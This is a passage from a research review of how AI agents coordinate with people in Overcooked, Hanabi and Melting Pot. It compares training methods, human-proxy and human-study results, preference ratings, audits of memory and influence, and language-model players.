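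The self-play and population-trained agents scored far lower with the human proxy than with their usual partners. The human-aware agents scored much higher with the proxy than either of these. Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person played all five layouts with one kind of agent. The human-aware agents scored higher than both other kinds in three layouts and about the same as the better of them in the other two. Their overall advantage was statistically significant, but smaller than in the tests with the proxy.

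The researchers suspect that the advantage shrank because people learn during a game. In Cramped Room, for example, self-play agents kept trying to carry soup along one route even when a person was standing in the way, and people learned to move. The proxy could not learn this. A rigid agent can therefore look worse with a proxy than with people, who make up for some of its failings.

The result also depends on which games are included. The researchers removed 41 of about 300 games after noticing that many people were watching the agent or getting in its way instead of cooking. With those games included, the human-aware agents' lead over self-play agents fell just short of statistical significance (p = .06). Excluding them is reasonable for measuring cooperation with a willing partner, but agents in everyday use would also meet people who test them.

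The reason the human-aware agents did better is unclear. They may have learned human habits, or their clumsy practice partner may have put them in a wider range of situations. Carroll and colleagues thought the second explanation unlikely, partly because the population-trained agents had also practised with several partners and still did badly. However, agents that train together tend to play alike, so those partners may not have been very varied. Gessler and colleagues' later success with unfamiliar starting states also makes the second explanation more plausible.

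### Overcooked: varied partners without human data

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tested whether varied partners could take the place of human data. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has two stages:

1. Train 32 agents separately in self-play, each with a different random seed. Save every agent before training, when it earns about half its final reward, and at the end.
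2. Freeze these 96 partners and train a new agent to play well with all of them.

Agents trained from different seeds develop different habits, such as going clockwise or anticlockwise in Coordination Ring. Earlier versions of each agent stand in for less skilled players. The partners are frozen, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

The researchers first tested the method with programs it had not trained with. The table gives the average number of soups delivered per game across the five layouts.

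| Partner | Fictitious Co-Play | Without the earlier versions |
|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

Training with less skilled partners greatly improved the agent's performance. Varying the partners' network design as well did not improve it further. More seeds helped up to a point. With the human proxy, the agent delivered 8.4 soups after training with 4 seeds, 10.6 with 32 and 10.8 with 128.

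Fictitious Co-Play also did better with the human proxy than Carroll and colleagues' human-aware method, even though the human-aware agent had trained with a similar model. But Strouse and colleagues had only five recorded human games per layout, which they divided between the proxy and the model that the human-aware agent trained with. More human data might have made the human-aware agent stronger.

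In the human study, 114 people recruited online each played 20 one-minute games, four in each kitchen, with partners in random order. After every two games, participants said which of their last two partners they preferred.

Teams with Fictitious Co-Play agents delivered the most soups on average, and no other agent did clearly better in any single kitchen. Human-aware agents did better than self-play agents, as they had with the human proxy. In this study, the agent that did best with program partners was also the best partner for people, but the programs included a model of human play and partners with very different levels of skill.

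In the recordings, people stood still for much of the game. Fictitious Co-Play agents had met this behaviour in training, while agents trained only with skilled partners had rarely seen it, which may explain why the method worked. Fictitious Co-Play agents also moved more than the other agents in every layout except Forced Coordination, which suggests they got stuck behind people less often. In kitchens with two pots, they used both about as evenly as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

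Participants preferred Fictitious Co-Play to every other method, though only narrowly to the human-aware agents (p = .047). Their preferences did not always match the scores. They clearly preferred human-aware agents to population-trained agents, even though teams with either delivered similar numbers of soups. In Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination, they sometimes preferred other partners to Fictitious Co-Play, although it scored at least as well.

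These differences appeared even though participants earned 10 cents per soup and so had a reason to favour partners who scored well. *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023) describes a study in which 130 students received a bonus for each layout where they reached a target score. Such payments encourage people to take the game seriously, but they may also make participants more likely to say they prefer the partners they score well with.

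### Hanabi: similar scores, different preferences

In Hanabi, agents that do about equally well with other programs can do very differently with people. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, collected earlier results for two learned agents. One, trained in ordinary self-play with the extra card-prediction task, averaged 21.1 points in cross-play but 9.2 with people. The other, an Other-Play agent, averaged 22.5 in cross-play and 15.8 with people. The human scores are rough because each participant played only one game with each agent and the experiment used only two shuffles of the deck.

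Siu and colleagues compared an Other-Play agent with SmartBot, a hand-written program that follows common human conventions. They chose each agent because it was the strongest available of its kind, and they expected people to do better with Other-Play and prefer it. After a practice game, 29 people played three games with each agent. The researchers varied the order and did not tell participants which agent was which.

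Scores with SmartBot and Other-Play did not differ significantly, but participants strongly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, understood it better and found it more reliable. The 19 experienced players rated Other-Play much lower than the 10 less experienced ones did, while both groups rated SmartBot about the same. All three people who reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference. One of them had scored 57 points over three games with Other-Play and 28 with SmartBot.

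Participants' comments suggest that the Other-Play agent misread their hints. One complained that the agent threw away a card after being given information about it. Others stopped trying to work with the agent, which made the game less demanding. Other-Play prepares an agent to play with unfamiliar partners who have also trained for such meetings, but human players have had no such training.

The study had only 29 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest difference in scores. It also tested just one learned agent, so it could not show whether people dislike learned partners in general.

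*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) returned to this question with 241 people and eight agents. Each person played four games with one agent and four with another, and rated both as teammates. Other-Play again rated low, but agents trained with off-belief learning, which starts from the literal content of hints, received some of the highest ratings. People can therefore prefer a learned partner to a hand-written one.

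The researchers also tested which measurements of an agent predict its ratings. The table gives the correlations, excluding an agent that moved at random. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

| Average score of the agent | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|
| With copies of itself | 0.17 |
| With separate runs of the same algorithm | 0.23 |
| With agents from other algorithms | 0.05 |
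| With people | 0.20 |

None of these scores is a good predictor of how people felt about a partner, and the score with agents from other algorithms is no better than chance. Even the score with people explains little. The variety of an agent's moves is a somewhat better predictor, with a correlation of 0.30.

Obvious mistakes seem to matter too. Participants could press a button whenever a partner's move looked questionable. In 43% of the presses that came after an agent played a card, the agent should have known that the card was unplayable. Siu and colleagues also estimate that ratings fall by 9 points out of 35 for each extra percentage point of moves in which an agent discards a card it should know is playable. This figure is much less certain because it extrapolates beyond the data. Apart from the random agent, no agent made this mistake in more than about half a percent of its moves.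 The ranking of the predictors is also uncertain because the study compared only seven agents.

### Human proxies for Hanabi

Human studies are slow and hard to repeat exactly, so Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues built human proxies that any researcher can test an agent with (*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, 2025). They started from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games on hanab.live, a public Hanabi website.

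Behaviour cloning alone produced fragile players. Two-player versions lost all their lives in 11% to 18% of games with their own copies, probably because a single mistake could lead to a position that the human games did not cover. The researchers improved them with reinforcement learning, but penalised them for moving away from human habits. The training program minimises

(1 − λ) × L + λ × D,

where L is the usual reinforcement learning loss, D measures how far the proxy's choices have moved from those of the cloned model, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. The finished two-player proxies lost all their lives in at most 0.1% of games and averaged about 23 points.

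The agents also remained fairly human-like. In human games kept out of training, their first choice matched the person's move 63% of the time. They gave hints on 45% to 48% of the turns when they could, compared with 47% for people.

Entrants to the challenge may use only 3,079 of the human games, because large collections of human data are rare outside games. They register their experiment in advance and get one run of 1,000 games with the proxies through an online service, so they cannot train against the proxies. The table shows the first two-player results.

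| Method | Uses the human games | Average score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | No | 21.04 | 22 |
| Human-aware training, as in Carroll and colleagues | Yes | 19.41 | 20 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | No | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-Play | No | 13.91 | 19 |
| Cloning plus reinforcement learning, as for the proxies | Yes | 12.76 | 15 |
| Ordinary self-play | No | 10.16 | 14 |
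| DeepSeek-R1, a language model, given the human conventions | No | 9.91 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 without the conventions | No | 5.43 | 0 |
| Behaviour cloning alone | Yes | 2.12 | 0 |

Fictitious Co-Play beat human-aware training when paired with people in Overcooked, but trailed it by more than 5 points when paired with the Hanabi proxies. This fits the theory, since practice with 36 self-play agents, each with its own conventions, broadens an agent's experience but does not teach it the conventions that people use. The evidence for the reversal is limited, because Dizdarević and colleagues trained only one Fictitious Co-Play agent and tested it with proxies instead of people.

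The challenge also has an optional test of how well agents predict human moves. The cloned agent made the best predictions of all the entrants but had the lowest score in play. The agent trained with off-belief learning cooperated far better, although its predictions were worse. An agent can predict what a person would usually do and still be a poor partner when the game reaches an unusual position.

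Results for off-belief learning and Other-Play show how much the choice of test partner matters. The first three score columns below and the ratings come from Siu and colleagues' 2025 study. The scores with proxies come from Dizdarević and colleagues, who may have used different trained agents.

| | Own copies | Same algorithm | Other algorithms | Human proxies | Ratings by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
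| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.2 | 23.9 | 13.5 | 21.0 | Among the highest |
| Other-Play | 23.9 | 23.0 | 16.4 | 13.9 | Low |

Other-Play seems to be the better partner for a mixed pool of programs, but off-belief learning seems better on both measures that involve human play. A varied pool is not necessarily a good substitute for people, because the programs in it may share few human habits.

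The proxies also represent a narrow group of players. The games used to build them all follow the H-Group conventions, a published collection of strategies that players on hanab.live combine in different ways and that casual players may not know. Dizdarević and colleagues accept that the proxies still need to be checked in games with real people, so an agent that scores 21 with a proxy might not score 21 with a person.

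### The convention gap

A score does not reveal how much players read into each other's hints. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, propose a way to detect this from records of Hanabi games. For every card a player plays, they calculate the probability that it would fail if hints meant only what they literally say. The convention gap is the average of these probabilities minus the share of plays that actually failed:

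gap = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)/n − (number of failed plays)/n,

where n is the number of plays and pᵢ is the literal failure probability of play i.

Suppose earlier hints tell Ana that one of her cards is red or blue and has a rank from 2 to 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack has reached 3. Between Ben's hand and the discard pile, Ana can also see one red 2, one red 3, one red 4 and one blue 3. No hints restrict her other cards. Counting the copies she cannot see gives the following possibilities for the card.

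| Possible card | Unseen copies | Playable now |
|---|---|---|
| Red 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Red 3 | 1 | No |
| Red 4 | 1 | No |
| Red 5 | 1 | No |
| Blue 2 | 1 | No |
| Blue 3 | 0 | No |
| Blue 4 | 2 | Yes |
| Blue 5 | 1 | No |

Three of the eight unseen copies are playable, so the literal failure probability is 5/8, or 62.5%. If players made 80 such plays and 10 failed, the observed failure rate would be 12.5% and the gap would be +50 percentage points. Ana and the other players would be failing much less often than expected from the literal hints alone, perhaps because partners point out cards as soon as they become playable.

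Fukushima and colleagues proved that the gap approaches zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the partner's choices reveal nothing beyond their literal content, and the player uses only information from the game. If the first and last conditions hold, a lasting gap is evidence that the partner's choices carried extra information.

The researchers applied the measure to recorded games between people and between people and three hand-written agents, as well as to simulated games between seven hand-written agents. They also had off-belief learning agents play with copies of themselves.

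| Players whose cards count | Average literal failure probability | Actual failure rate | Convention gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with people | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| People with AI partners | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| Hand-written agents with each other | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.6 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.4 |
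| Off-belief learning, level 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | +16.9 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | +19.9 |
| Off-belief learning, level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.7 |

People playing Hanabi together took risks that would have been reckless if hints had only their literal meaning, yet they rarely failed. Simply choosing the safest-looking card would not explain this, because on the same turns, the card least likely to fail based on the hints' literal meaning would have failed 15.6% of the time.

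The hand-written agents mostly avoided such risks. About 82% of their plays were certain to succeed, so the gap for those plays was necessarily zero. The result therefore applies to cautious programs, not to AI players in general. The off-belief learning agents, for example, have a gap close to zero only at level 1, which has no conventions. At higher levels, they play cards that look riskier and still fail less often.

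People's results also depended on their partner. With an agent called Outer, which gives new information regardless of how the person will act on it, 34.4% of their plays failed. With two agents that choose hints to prompt a particular action, the failure rates were 14.4% and 17.6%. The cards people played looked about equally risky with all three agents. The difference also appeared when Fukushima and colleagues compared the same people with different partners, so differences between the people who played with each agent don't fully explain it.

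When people played with each other, cards that no hint had pointed to failed 22.3% of the time, far below the literal prediction of 68.5%. With AI partners, they failed 84.3% of the time, above the prediction of 72.2%. People may have expected the agents to follow conventions that the agents did not use, but the gap alone cannot confirm this.

Two of the 228 participants made 53% of the human plays in the games with AI partners. The main result does not depend on them, since the gap is +14.6 points if every participant counts equally and +16.8 without those two. The comparison between games people played with each other and games they played with AI partners is weaker, because the games came from different websites and different groups of players. Many players on hanab.live know its published conventions, and the researchers kept only finished games.

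A larger gap also does not mean better cooperation. One of the three agents that played with people interpreted their hints as instructions. Its plays had a gap of +16.9 points, and 15.4% of them failed. The other two agents had gaps of zero and almost never failed because they played only safe cards. A gap similar to that of human pairs does not show that an agent uses human conventions, either. Off-belief learning agents, trained without human data, reached +21.7 points when playing with copies of themselves.

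### Proxies, scores and preferences

Researchers can test whether an agent works well with people by pairing it with a human proxy, measuring scores with real people, or asking people which partner they prefer. Each method can miss something another would reveal.

| Measure | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Score with a human proxy | Whether an agent fits the recorded habits of a particular group, in thousands of repeatable games | How people learn, lose trust or give up; how people outside the group play |
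| Score with people | How well the team does, including any adjustments people make | Which player did the work or adapted to the other; whether people would want to play again |
| Stated preference | Whether people find a partner understandable, reliable and pleasant to work with | Whether the team performs well |

Siu and colleagues note in their 2025 paper that agents trained on human games probably do not capture how people change their effort or strategy after losing trust in a partner. The people who gave up on Other-Play changed in this way. A proxy trained on games between committed players would keep giving careful hints, so its score could hide the problem.

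Scores with people reflect how they react to an agent, but a good score may come from the person's patience. In Carroll and colleagues' study, people worked around rigid agents, which raised the team's score without making the agents any better at coordinating. People's preferences can reveal how much of a burden this is, but they also depend on what people compare a partner with. Most of these studies asked people to judge one program against another, so even the favourite might fall well short of a human teammate. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) allows a comparison with human teammates because its 94 participants played two games of Hanabi with another person, two with a hand-written agent and two with a learned one.

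### Melting Pot: little evidence from human play

There is much less evidence about people in Melting Pot than in Overcooked or Hanabi. Agapiou and colleagues hope that research on many interacting agents will lead to technology that is more compatible with people. But the standard scores in both releases and in the 2023 contest come from games in which every player is a program, so they do not measure how well agents would do with human partners.

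People in the Overcooked and Hanabi experiments always shared the agent's reward, so the results do not show how people and agents would interact when their rewards differ. In Clean Up, a Melting Pot game, an agent could score well by eating apples while a person cleaned the river. The person might tolerate this, stop cleaning or use the beam to retaliate. A study would need to record the person's reward as well as the agent's.

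Some strategies that scored well in the contest could fail badly with people. In Territory: Rooms, for example, the winning agents would presumably target a person who did not know their recognition sequence.

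## Audits of what trained agents rely on

An agent's score, whether its partners were programs or people, does not show whether the agent used what its partner did earlier in the game or followed a fixed routine that happened to suit the partner. Some researchers therefore examine records of play to find out what agents' actions depend on.

### Measuring memory and influence

*Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) audited multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) agents in 37 scenarios, including two-player Hanabi, the five original Overcooked layouts and 11 OvercookedV2 layouts. In a Dec-POMDP, each member of a team sees only part of the situation. In theory, the team therefore has to use past observations to work out what is hidden, and its members have to coordinate despite their partial views. The audit examined whether agents can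 score well in popular tests without doing either.

Tessera and colleagues used two standard algorithms, IPPO and MAPPO. The two differ mainly in training, when MAPPO estimates how well a game is going using information that the individual player lacks. For example, *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) describes a version for Hanabi that also uses the player's own cards. Tessera and colleagues trained recurrent agents, which carry a memory from one step to the next, and memoryless agents, which react only to their current observation. They did ten training runs of each kind, and all agents played with the teammates they had trained with.

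The researchers asked four questions about each scenario:

- *Does memory help?* Recurrent agents must score significantly higher than memoryless ones, and their actions must depend on their memory as well as on what they currently see.
- *Does private information flow between teammates?* What one agent has seen and done must help predict a teammate's action, beyond what the teammate's own observations and history already reveal.
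- *Are simultaneous actions coupled?* Two agents' actions at the same moment must match up more closely than their current observations explain.
- *Is there influence over time?* One agent's past must help predict what a teammate does next, beyond what the teammate's own past reveals.

For private information flow from agent i to agent j, the measure is

I(hᵢ ; aⱼ | hⱼ) / H(aⱼ | hⱼ),

where aⱼ is agent j's action, and hᵢ and hⱼ are everything each agent has seen and done so far, including its current observation. The lower term, H, is the uncertainty about j's action that remains for someone who knows hⱼ. The upper term, I, is how much of that uncertainty disappears when the person also learns hᵢ. Suppose j's history leaves four equally likely actions, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. If i's history narrows them to two, 1 bit remains, and the measure is (2 − 1) / 2 = 50%.

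Estimates of these quantities are often above zero even when there is no connection, so Tessera and colleagues shuffled each agent's actions within every game, repeated the calculation, and counted an effect only if the real value was higher than the shuffled average. For the last three questions, a scenario passed if any agent from any training set-up showed the effect.

### Differences between the testbeds

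The table shows how many scenarios met each condition.

| | Hanabi | Overcooked | OvercookedV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory helps | 0 of 1 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 11 |
| Private information flows between teammates | 0 of 1 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 9 of 11 (82%) |
| Simultaneous actions are coupled | 0 of 1 | 5 of 5 | 9 of 11 |
| There is influence over time | 1 of 1 | 2 of 5 | 11 of 11 |

Memory did help in 16 of the 37 scenarios, including all 12 combat maps modelled on the video game *StarCraft II*, so the test can detect a benefit. Memory was not expected to help in the original Overcooked, since both cooks see the whole kitchen. But in the Asymmetric Advantages layout, the recurrent agents scored a median of 220 points less than the memoryless ones, or 11 soups a game. A recurrent network can learn to ignore its memory, so a deficit this large suggests training problems.

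The same problem makes the result for OvercookedV2 hard to interpret. Gessler and colleagues had thought that agents needed memory there, but in the audit, recurrent agents scored about 61 points lower than memoryless ones in Demo Cook Simple. Agents may need little memory in that setting because the ingredients in the pot continue to show the recipe. The recurrent agents may also have been poorly trained.

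Tessera and colleagues take the rise from 20% to 82% as confirmation that their measure of private information works, because the rise matches the purpose of OvercookedV2. But the comparison is slightly uneven, because each original layout had two chances to pass and each OvercookedV2 layout had four. They used only IPPO in the original kitchens, where MAPPO would have had nothing extra to see. Only six of the 11 OvercookedV2 layouts are new, so at least three of the nine that passed must be versions of the original five kitchens, where a hidden recipe does not explain the result.

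Another problem is that the measure's exact value should be zero for every agent in the audit. During a game, each agent chooses its action using its own observations, its own memory and an independent random draw, so someone who knew all of agent j's history could not predict j's action any better by learning what agent i had seen. Positive estimates can still arise because the calculation uses limited data and condenses each history into a network's memory state or a short window of recent steps. Shuffling the actions does not correct this error, since it also breaks the link between an agent's actions and its own observations.

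The error can be large. In the original Overcooked layouts, the corresponding measure of history use ranges from 10% to 17% for memoryless agents, even though they cannot use their history. The contrast between the two versions of Overcooked fits their designs, but it does not show how often one cook's private knowledge changed what the other did. A more direct test would change the recipe that the informed cook sees and record whether the partner acts differently.

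All the original layouts showed simultaneous coupling, but only two showed influence over time. Tessera and colleagues interpret this as a sign of rigid conventions about where each cook goes, which would fit the brittle routines that Gessler and colleagues found. However, the coupling is weak, accounting for only 1% to 2% of the remaining uncertainty.

### Why memory added so little in Hanabi

In Hanabi, where the maximum score is 25, recurrent agents scored a median of only 0.28 points more than memoryless ones, and the difference was not significant. This is surprising because players may need to use a hint several turns after receiving it, so memory should help.

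Much of the explanation probably lies in how the software describes the game to an agent. The standard observation designed by Bard and colleagues includes everything that past hints have revealed about each card. They note that this "removes the memory task", which people tend to find an uninteresting distraction, and they offer a minimal version without the record for researchers who want to study memory. According to the documentation of PettingZoo, a library of multi-agent environments, the record has 35 yes-or-no entries for each card: 25 for the combinations of colour and rank that are still possible, five for a revealed colour and five for a revealed rank. If Ben told Ana six turns ago that her second card was red, her observation still includes that fact.

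The record omits the circumstances of the hint, such as which other hints Ben could have given. A memoryless agent can take these into account right after the hint if its observation includes the partner's last action, as it did for one of the agents that Bard and colleagues tested. In a two-player game, nothing else has happened since the agent's own last turn, so memory would mainly help it work out what older moves implied. If the audited agents received the standard record, as seems likely, the result shows that they needed little memory beyond it, but not that a player could do without the history of the game.

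Tessera and colleagues also stress that they audited the behaviour that IPPO and MAPPO produce, and that stronger or weaker algorithms might give different results in the same scenario. This matters especially in Hanabi, where they say both algorithms failed to make good use of memory. MAPPO also scored a median of 1.3 points less than IPPO in the audit, although *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* reports similar scores for the two algorithms with two players. The 1.3-point gap is more than four times the gain from memory, so a modest benefit from memory could easily depend on how researchers train the agents.

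Other Hanabi agents do have memory. *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), for example, describes a network with two recurrent layers. But including memory in an agent doesn't show that it raises the score. With two players, Bard and colleagues' recurrent agent averaged 22.73 points and their memoryless agent 20.64, but the recurrent agent had 200 times as much training. A clearer test would train several strong algorithms with and without memory, once with the standard record of hints and once with the minimal observation.

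*Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the same group, also found that memoryless and recurrent IPPO agents scored almost the same in Hanabi. The researchers argue that agents often succeed by relying on simple conventions, without using their partial view to reconstruct a Markov state, which contains everything relevant for predicting what comes next. In Hanabi, however, the agents did use what they saw. The statistical link between their observations and actions was 69% of its possible maximum, while the link between memory and actions was 32%. The researchers conclude that Hanabi requires agents to use their observations but does not adequately test reasoning about others over time. They add that their agents saw the whole discard pile, and that a more limited view might require memory.

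The 69% figure is hard to reconcile with the 2026 audit, which found a link of only 10% to 14% between observations and actions in Hanabi. The studies' different scales do not explain the drop. The 2025 study divided by the largest uncertainty that the number of actions allows, while the 2026 audit divided by the agent's actual uncertainty. Since the actual uncertainty cannot be larger, the 2026 percentage should be at least as high for the same behaviour. Both studies also found similar scores with and without memory, which is firmer evidence than either percentage.

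Neither study tested Hanabi agents with strangers, where memory might matter more. The 2025 study illustrates this with an invented game in which four agents earn points by predicting one another's actions. Agents with neither memory nor observations scored 9.23, close to the 9.97 of agents with both, because all four had settled into predictable patterns. When the researchers replaced two of the four with scripted players, scores fell to between 4.0 and 4.8 for every kind of agent. They then trained new agents alongside scripted players that started each game at a random point in a cycle. Recurrent agents learned to recognise the cycle, memoryless ones did worse, and agents without observations failed. An agent that gains nothing from memory with familiar partners may therefore still need it to work out a stranger's habits.

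### Who does the work in Overcooked

*Who is Helping Whom* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) examines how a team's score relates to cooperation. It uses Forced Coordination for required cooperation, where the team cannot reach its goal unless everyone takes part, and Counter Circuit for non-required cooperation, where one member could reach the goal alone.

To measure how much the cooks rely on each other, the researchers translate each game into simple facts, such as "there is an onion on the counter". Every action has preconditions, which must be true before it, and effects, which become true after it. An interdependence occurs when an effect of one cook's action is a precondition of the other cook's later action. If one cook puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up, that counts as one interdependence.

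A handoff between two cooks is constructive if the object contributes to the team's goal and the cooks are not just passing it back and forth. For example, a passed onion has to end up in a soup, the first cook must not get it back in the same state, and the second cook must not have held it in that state before. The researchers also count offers, which are actions that the partner could build on, such as leaving an onion within reach.

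Biswas and colleagues recruited 36 people, including five for a pilot study, to play with four kinds of agent. One was trained with Fictitious Co-Play, and the others with MEP, HSP and COLE, three later methods that also use a varied set of training partners. The table gives averages per game and the share of people's offers that the agent did not take up.

| Agent | Counter Circuit: score | Constructive | Not taken up | Forced Coordination: score | Constructive | Not taken up |
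|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.9 | 70% | 56.9 | 11.4 | 38% |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.9 | 82% | 44.1 | 8.7 | 40% |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.4 | 81% | 60.6 | 12.1 | 41% |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 22.6 | 1.0 | 98% | 35.3 | 7.1 | 37% |

The teams with the highest average score in the table were people playing with COLE agents in Counter Circuit, and these partners hardly relied on each other. They delivered almost four soups a game with about two constructive interdependencies. A team that passed every onion across the counter would have had three per soup.

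In Forced Coordination, three onions and a dish have to cross the counter for every soup, so higher scores almost automatically go with more interdependence. All four kinds of team average about four constructive interdependencies per soup. Biswas and colleagues present the link between score and interdependence as a sign that the score reflects cooperation in this layout, but measuring interdependence is more informative in kitchens where cooperation is optional.

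The share of offers not taken up probably overstates how often agents rejected help, because it includes onions that people may have put down just to free their hands. To remove this doubt about intentions, the researchers also paired the agents with a scripted cook that kept placing onions on the counter in Counter Circuit. The agents ignored between 76% and 100% of these offers. Those trained with HSP and Fictitious Co-Play delivered no soup, although one cook can do every step in this kitchen. Counters full of onions may have been unfamiliar to them, so the failure could be due to poor state coverage as well as an inability to recognise an offer.

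A low count also doesn't show who made the soups. The two cooks may have worked separately, or the person may have made all the soups while the agent kept out of the way. To tell these cases apart, researchers also need to count each cook's useful steps. In *Coordination Matters*, Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026) propose recording how teams divide work and how often members get in each other's way, complete joint tasks and waste time. They tested these measures in a task-allocation game, a foraging game and a simulated warehouse, and found that teams with nearly identical scores could differ substantially in how they coordinated.

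### What an audit of Melting Pot would need

No published audit of this kind appears to cover Melting Pot. Tessera and colleagues studied only teams with a shared reward, and the ability profiles of the 2023 contest entries were based on scores. *JaxMARL* (Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) includes a simpler set of worlds modelled on Melting Pot's Prisoner's Dilemma and similar substrates, and researchers could start there.

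The existing measures would not be enough, because they do not distinguish help from exploitation. In Clean Up, a free rider might head for the orchard whenever another player enters the river. The cleaner would then strongly influence the free rider, which would depend on the cleaner's work for its apples. An audit would have to record how each player's actions change the others' rewards, and how much reward the player gives up by taking them. It would also have to count help given and received separately for each player, since Biswas and colleagues' definition of constructive interdependence assumes a common goal.

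Records of ordinary play may also be insufficient to show what an agent's cooperation depends on. An agent that always cooperates and one that cooperates only with cooperators behave identically until somebody defects. Researchers would need to make a co-player defect at chosen moments, then see whether the agent retaliates and whether it later cooperates again. They could repeat the test after erasing the agent's memory of the defection, to find out whether its response depends on remembering who defected. They would also need to estimate how much the agent could have gained by defecting, because cooperating when there is nothing to gain from defection is no evidence that it would cooperate when there is.

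## Language models as players

The agents described so far either learned by playing the game or followed rules their designers wrote for it. A language model can play without such training or rules. A program, which researchers call a scaffold, describes the situation in words, the model replies with a move, and the scaffold carries it out. The scaffold can also keep notes between turns, reject illegal moves or ask the model to check its answer.

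Two copies of a language model have not trained together in the game, so they have not adapted to each other's habits there. In theory, this should remove one cause of failure with strangers, because an agent that never trained in an Overcooked kitchen has not become used to a narrow range of kitchen states. Incompatible conventions should remain a problem, since two models may disagree about the obvious way to signal even though the text they learn from covers many games and includes published Hanabi strategies.

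### Overcooked without training in the game

*LLM-Coordination* (Agashe, Fan and colleagues, 2023) tested language models in the five original kitchens. The strongest, a January 2024 version of GPT-4-turbo, outscored two kinds of reinforcement learning agent in three of the five kitchens when paired with a copy of itself. GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model, scored between 33 and 67 points, or two to three soups a game.

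The researchers then paired GPT-4-turbo with a human proxy trained on Carroll and colleagues' recorded games. The table compares GPT-4-turbo with the human-aware agent from the same study. Scores with the proxy are averages over the two starting positions.

| Layout | GPT-4-turbo with its own copy | GPT-4-turbo with the proxy | Human-aware agent with the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 173 | 160 | 160 |
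| Asymmetric Advantages | 260 | 190 | 126 |
| Coordination Ring | 140 | 150 | 128 |
| Forced Coordination | 180 | 100 | 68 |
| Counter Circuit | 160 | 120 | 64 |

GPT-4-turbo matched or beat the human-aware agent in every layout, although it had never practised with a model of human play. In four layouts it scored lower with the proxy than with a copy of itself, but the proxy is also a weaker player. These results fit the idea that narrow experience causes much of the trouble in Overcooked.

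However, the comparison is not quite fair to the trained agent, because GPT-4-turbo chose tasks such as "pick up an onion from this dispenser" and hand-written code turned each task into steps. The human-aware agent had to choose every step itself, including how to get round its partner. Some of the language model's apparent robustness may come from the code. Agashe and colleagues also ran only one game from each position with the proxy, and they note that the model was too slow for real-time play.

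### Kitchens where the cooks can talk

*Collab-Overcooked* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder kitchen in which the cooks exchange messages. As in Forced Coordination, a counter separates them. One cook has the ingredients, dishes, chopping board and blender, and the other has the pot, oven and serving area. Only one of them knows the recipe. The 30 tasks span six levels of difficulty, and at higher levels one cook must take more actions on the other's behalf. Teams have 1.5 times the shortest possible completion time.

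A final success rate does not show how far a team got or who made the mistake. The researchers therefore wrote out the correct sequences of actions for each task and gave each cook a progress score,

(1 + β²) × D / (m + β² × n),

where m is the number of actions in the correct sequence, n is the number the cook took, and D is the largest number of the cook's actions that match the sequence in the right order. The constant β, set to 0.95, determines how heavily wasted actions count. If several sequences are correct, the best match counts.

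Suppose the correct sequence has 8 actions, and a cook takes 10, of which 6 match. The progress score is (1.9025 × 6) / (8 + 0.9025 × 10), or about 0.67. If the partner then asks for the right next action and the cook performs it, the score rises to 0.74. A useless action would lower it to 0.64. Sun and colleagues count a request as correct if the actions it asks for would raise the score, and they judge responses the same way.

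Both cooks ran on the same language model. The table gives the share of attempts in which the team completed the dish, for three models released in 2024.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 86% | 68% | 34% | 2% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 88% | 76% | 56% | 22% | 4% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 70% | 42% | 22% | 6% | 0% | 0% |

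Ten human participants did almost perfectly at every level. Most of the larger models were better at responding to requests than at making them. In the published version of the paper, Sun and colleagues extended the comparison to 13 models and reported the same weakness in starting collaboration and adapting as a task goes on.

The researchers used level 3 tasks to look for the cause. Four models usually got the first joint action right and did worse on later ones. Rewriting the recipe so that each step was a single action helped, but performance still declined from step to step. When the researchers moved a difficult later action to the start of the task, the models did much better on it. This showed that the actions were not too hard, but the models seemed to lose track of their place in the plan, which would also be a problem for a cook working alone.

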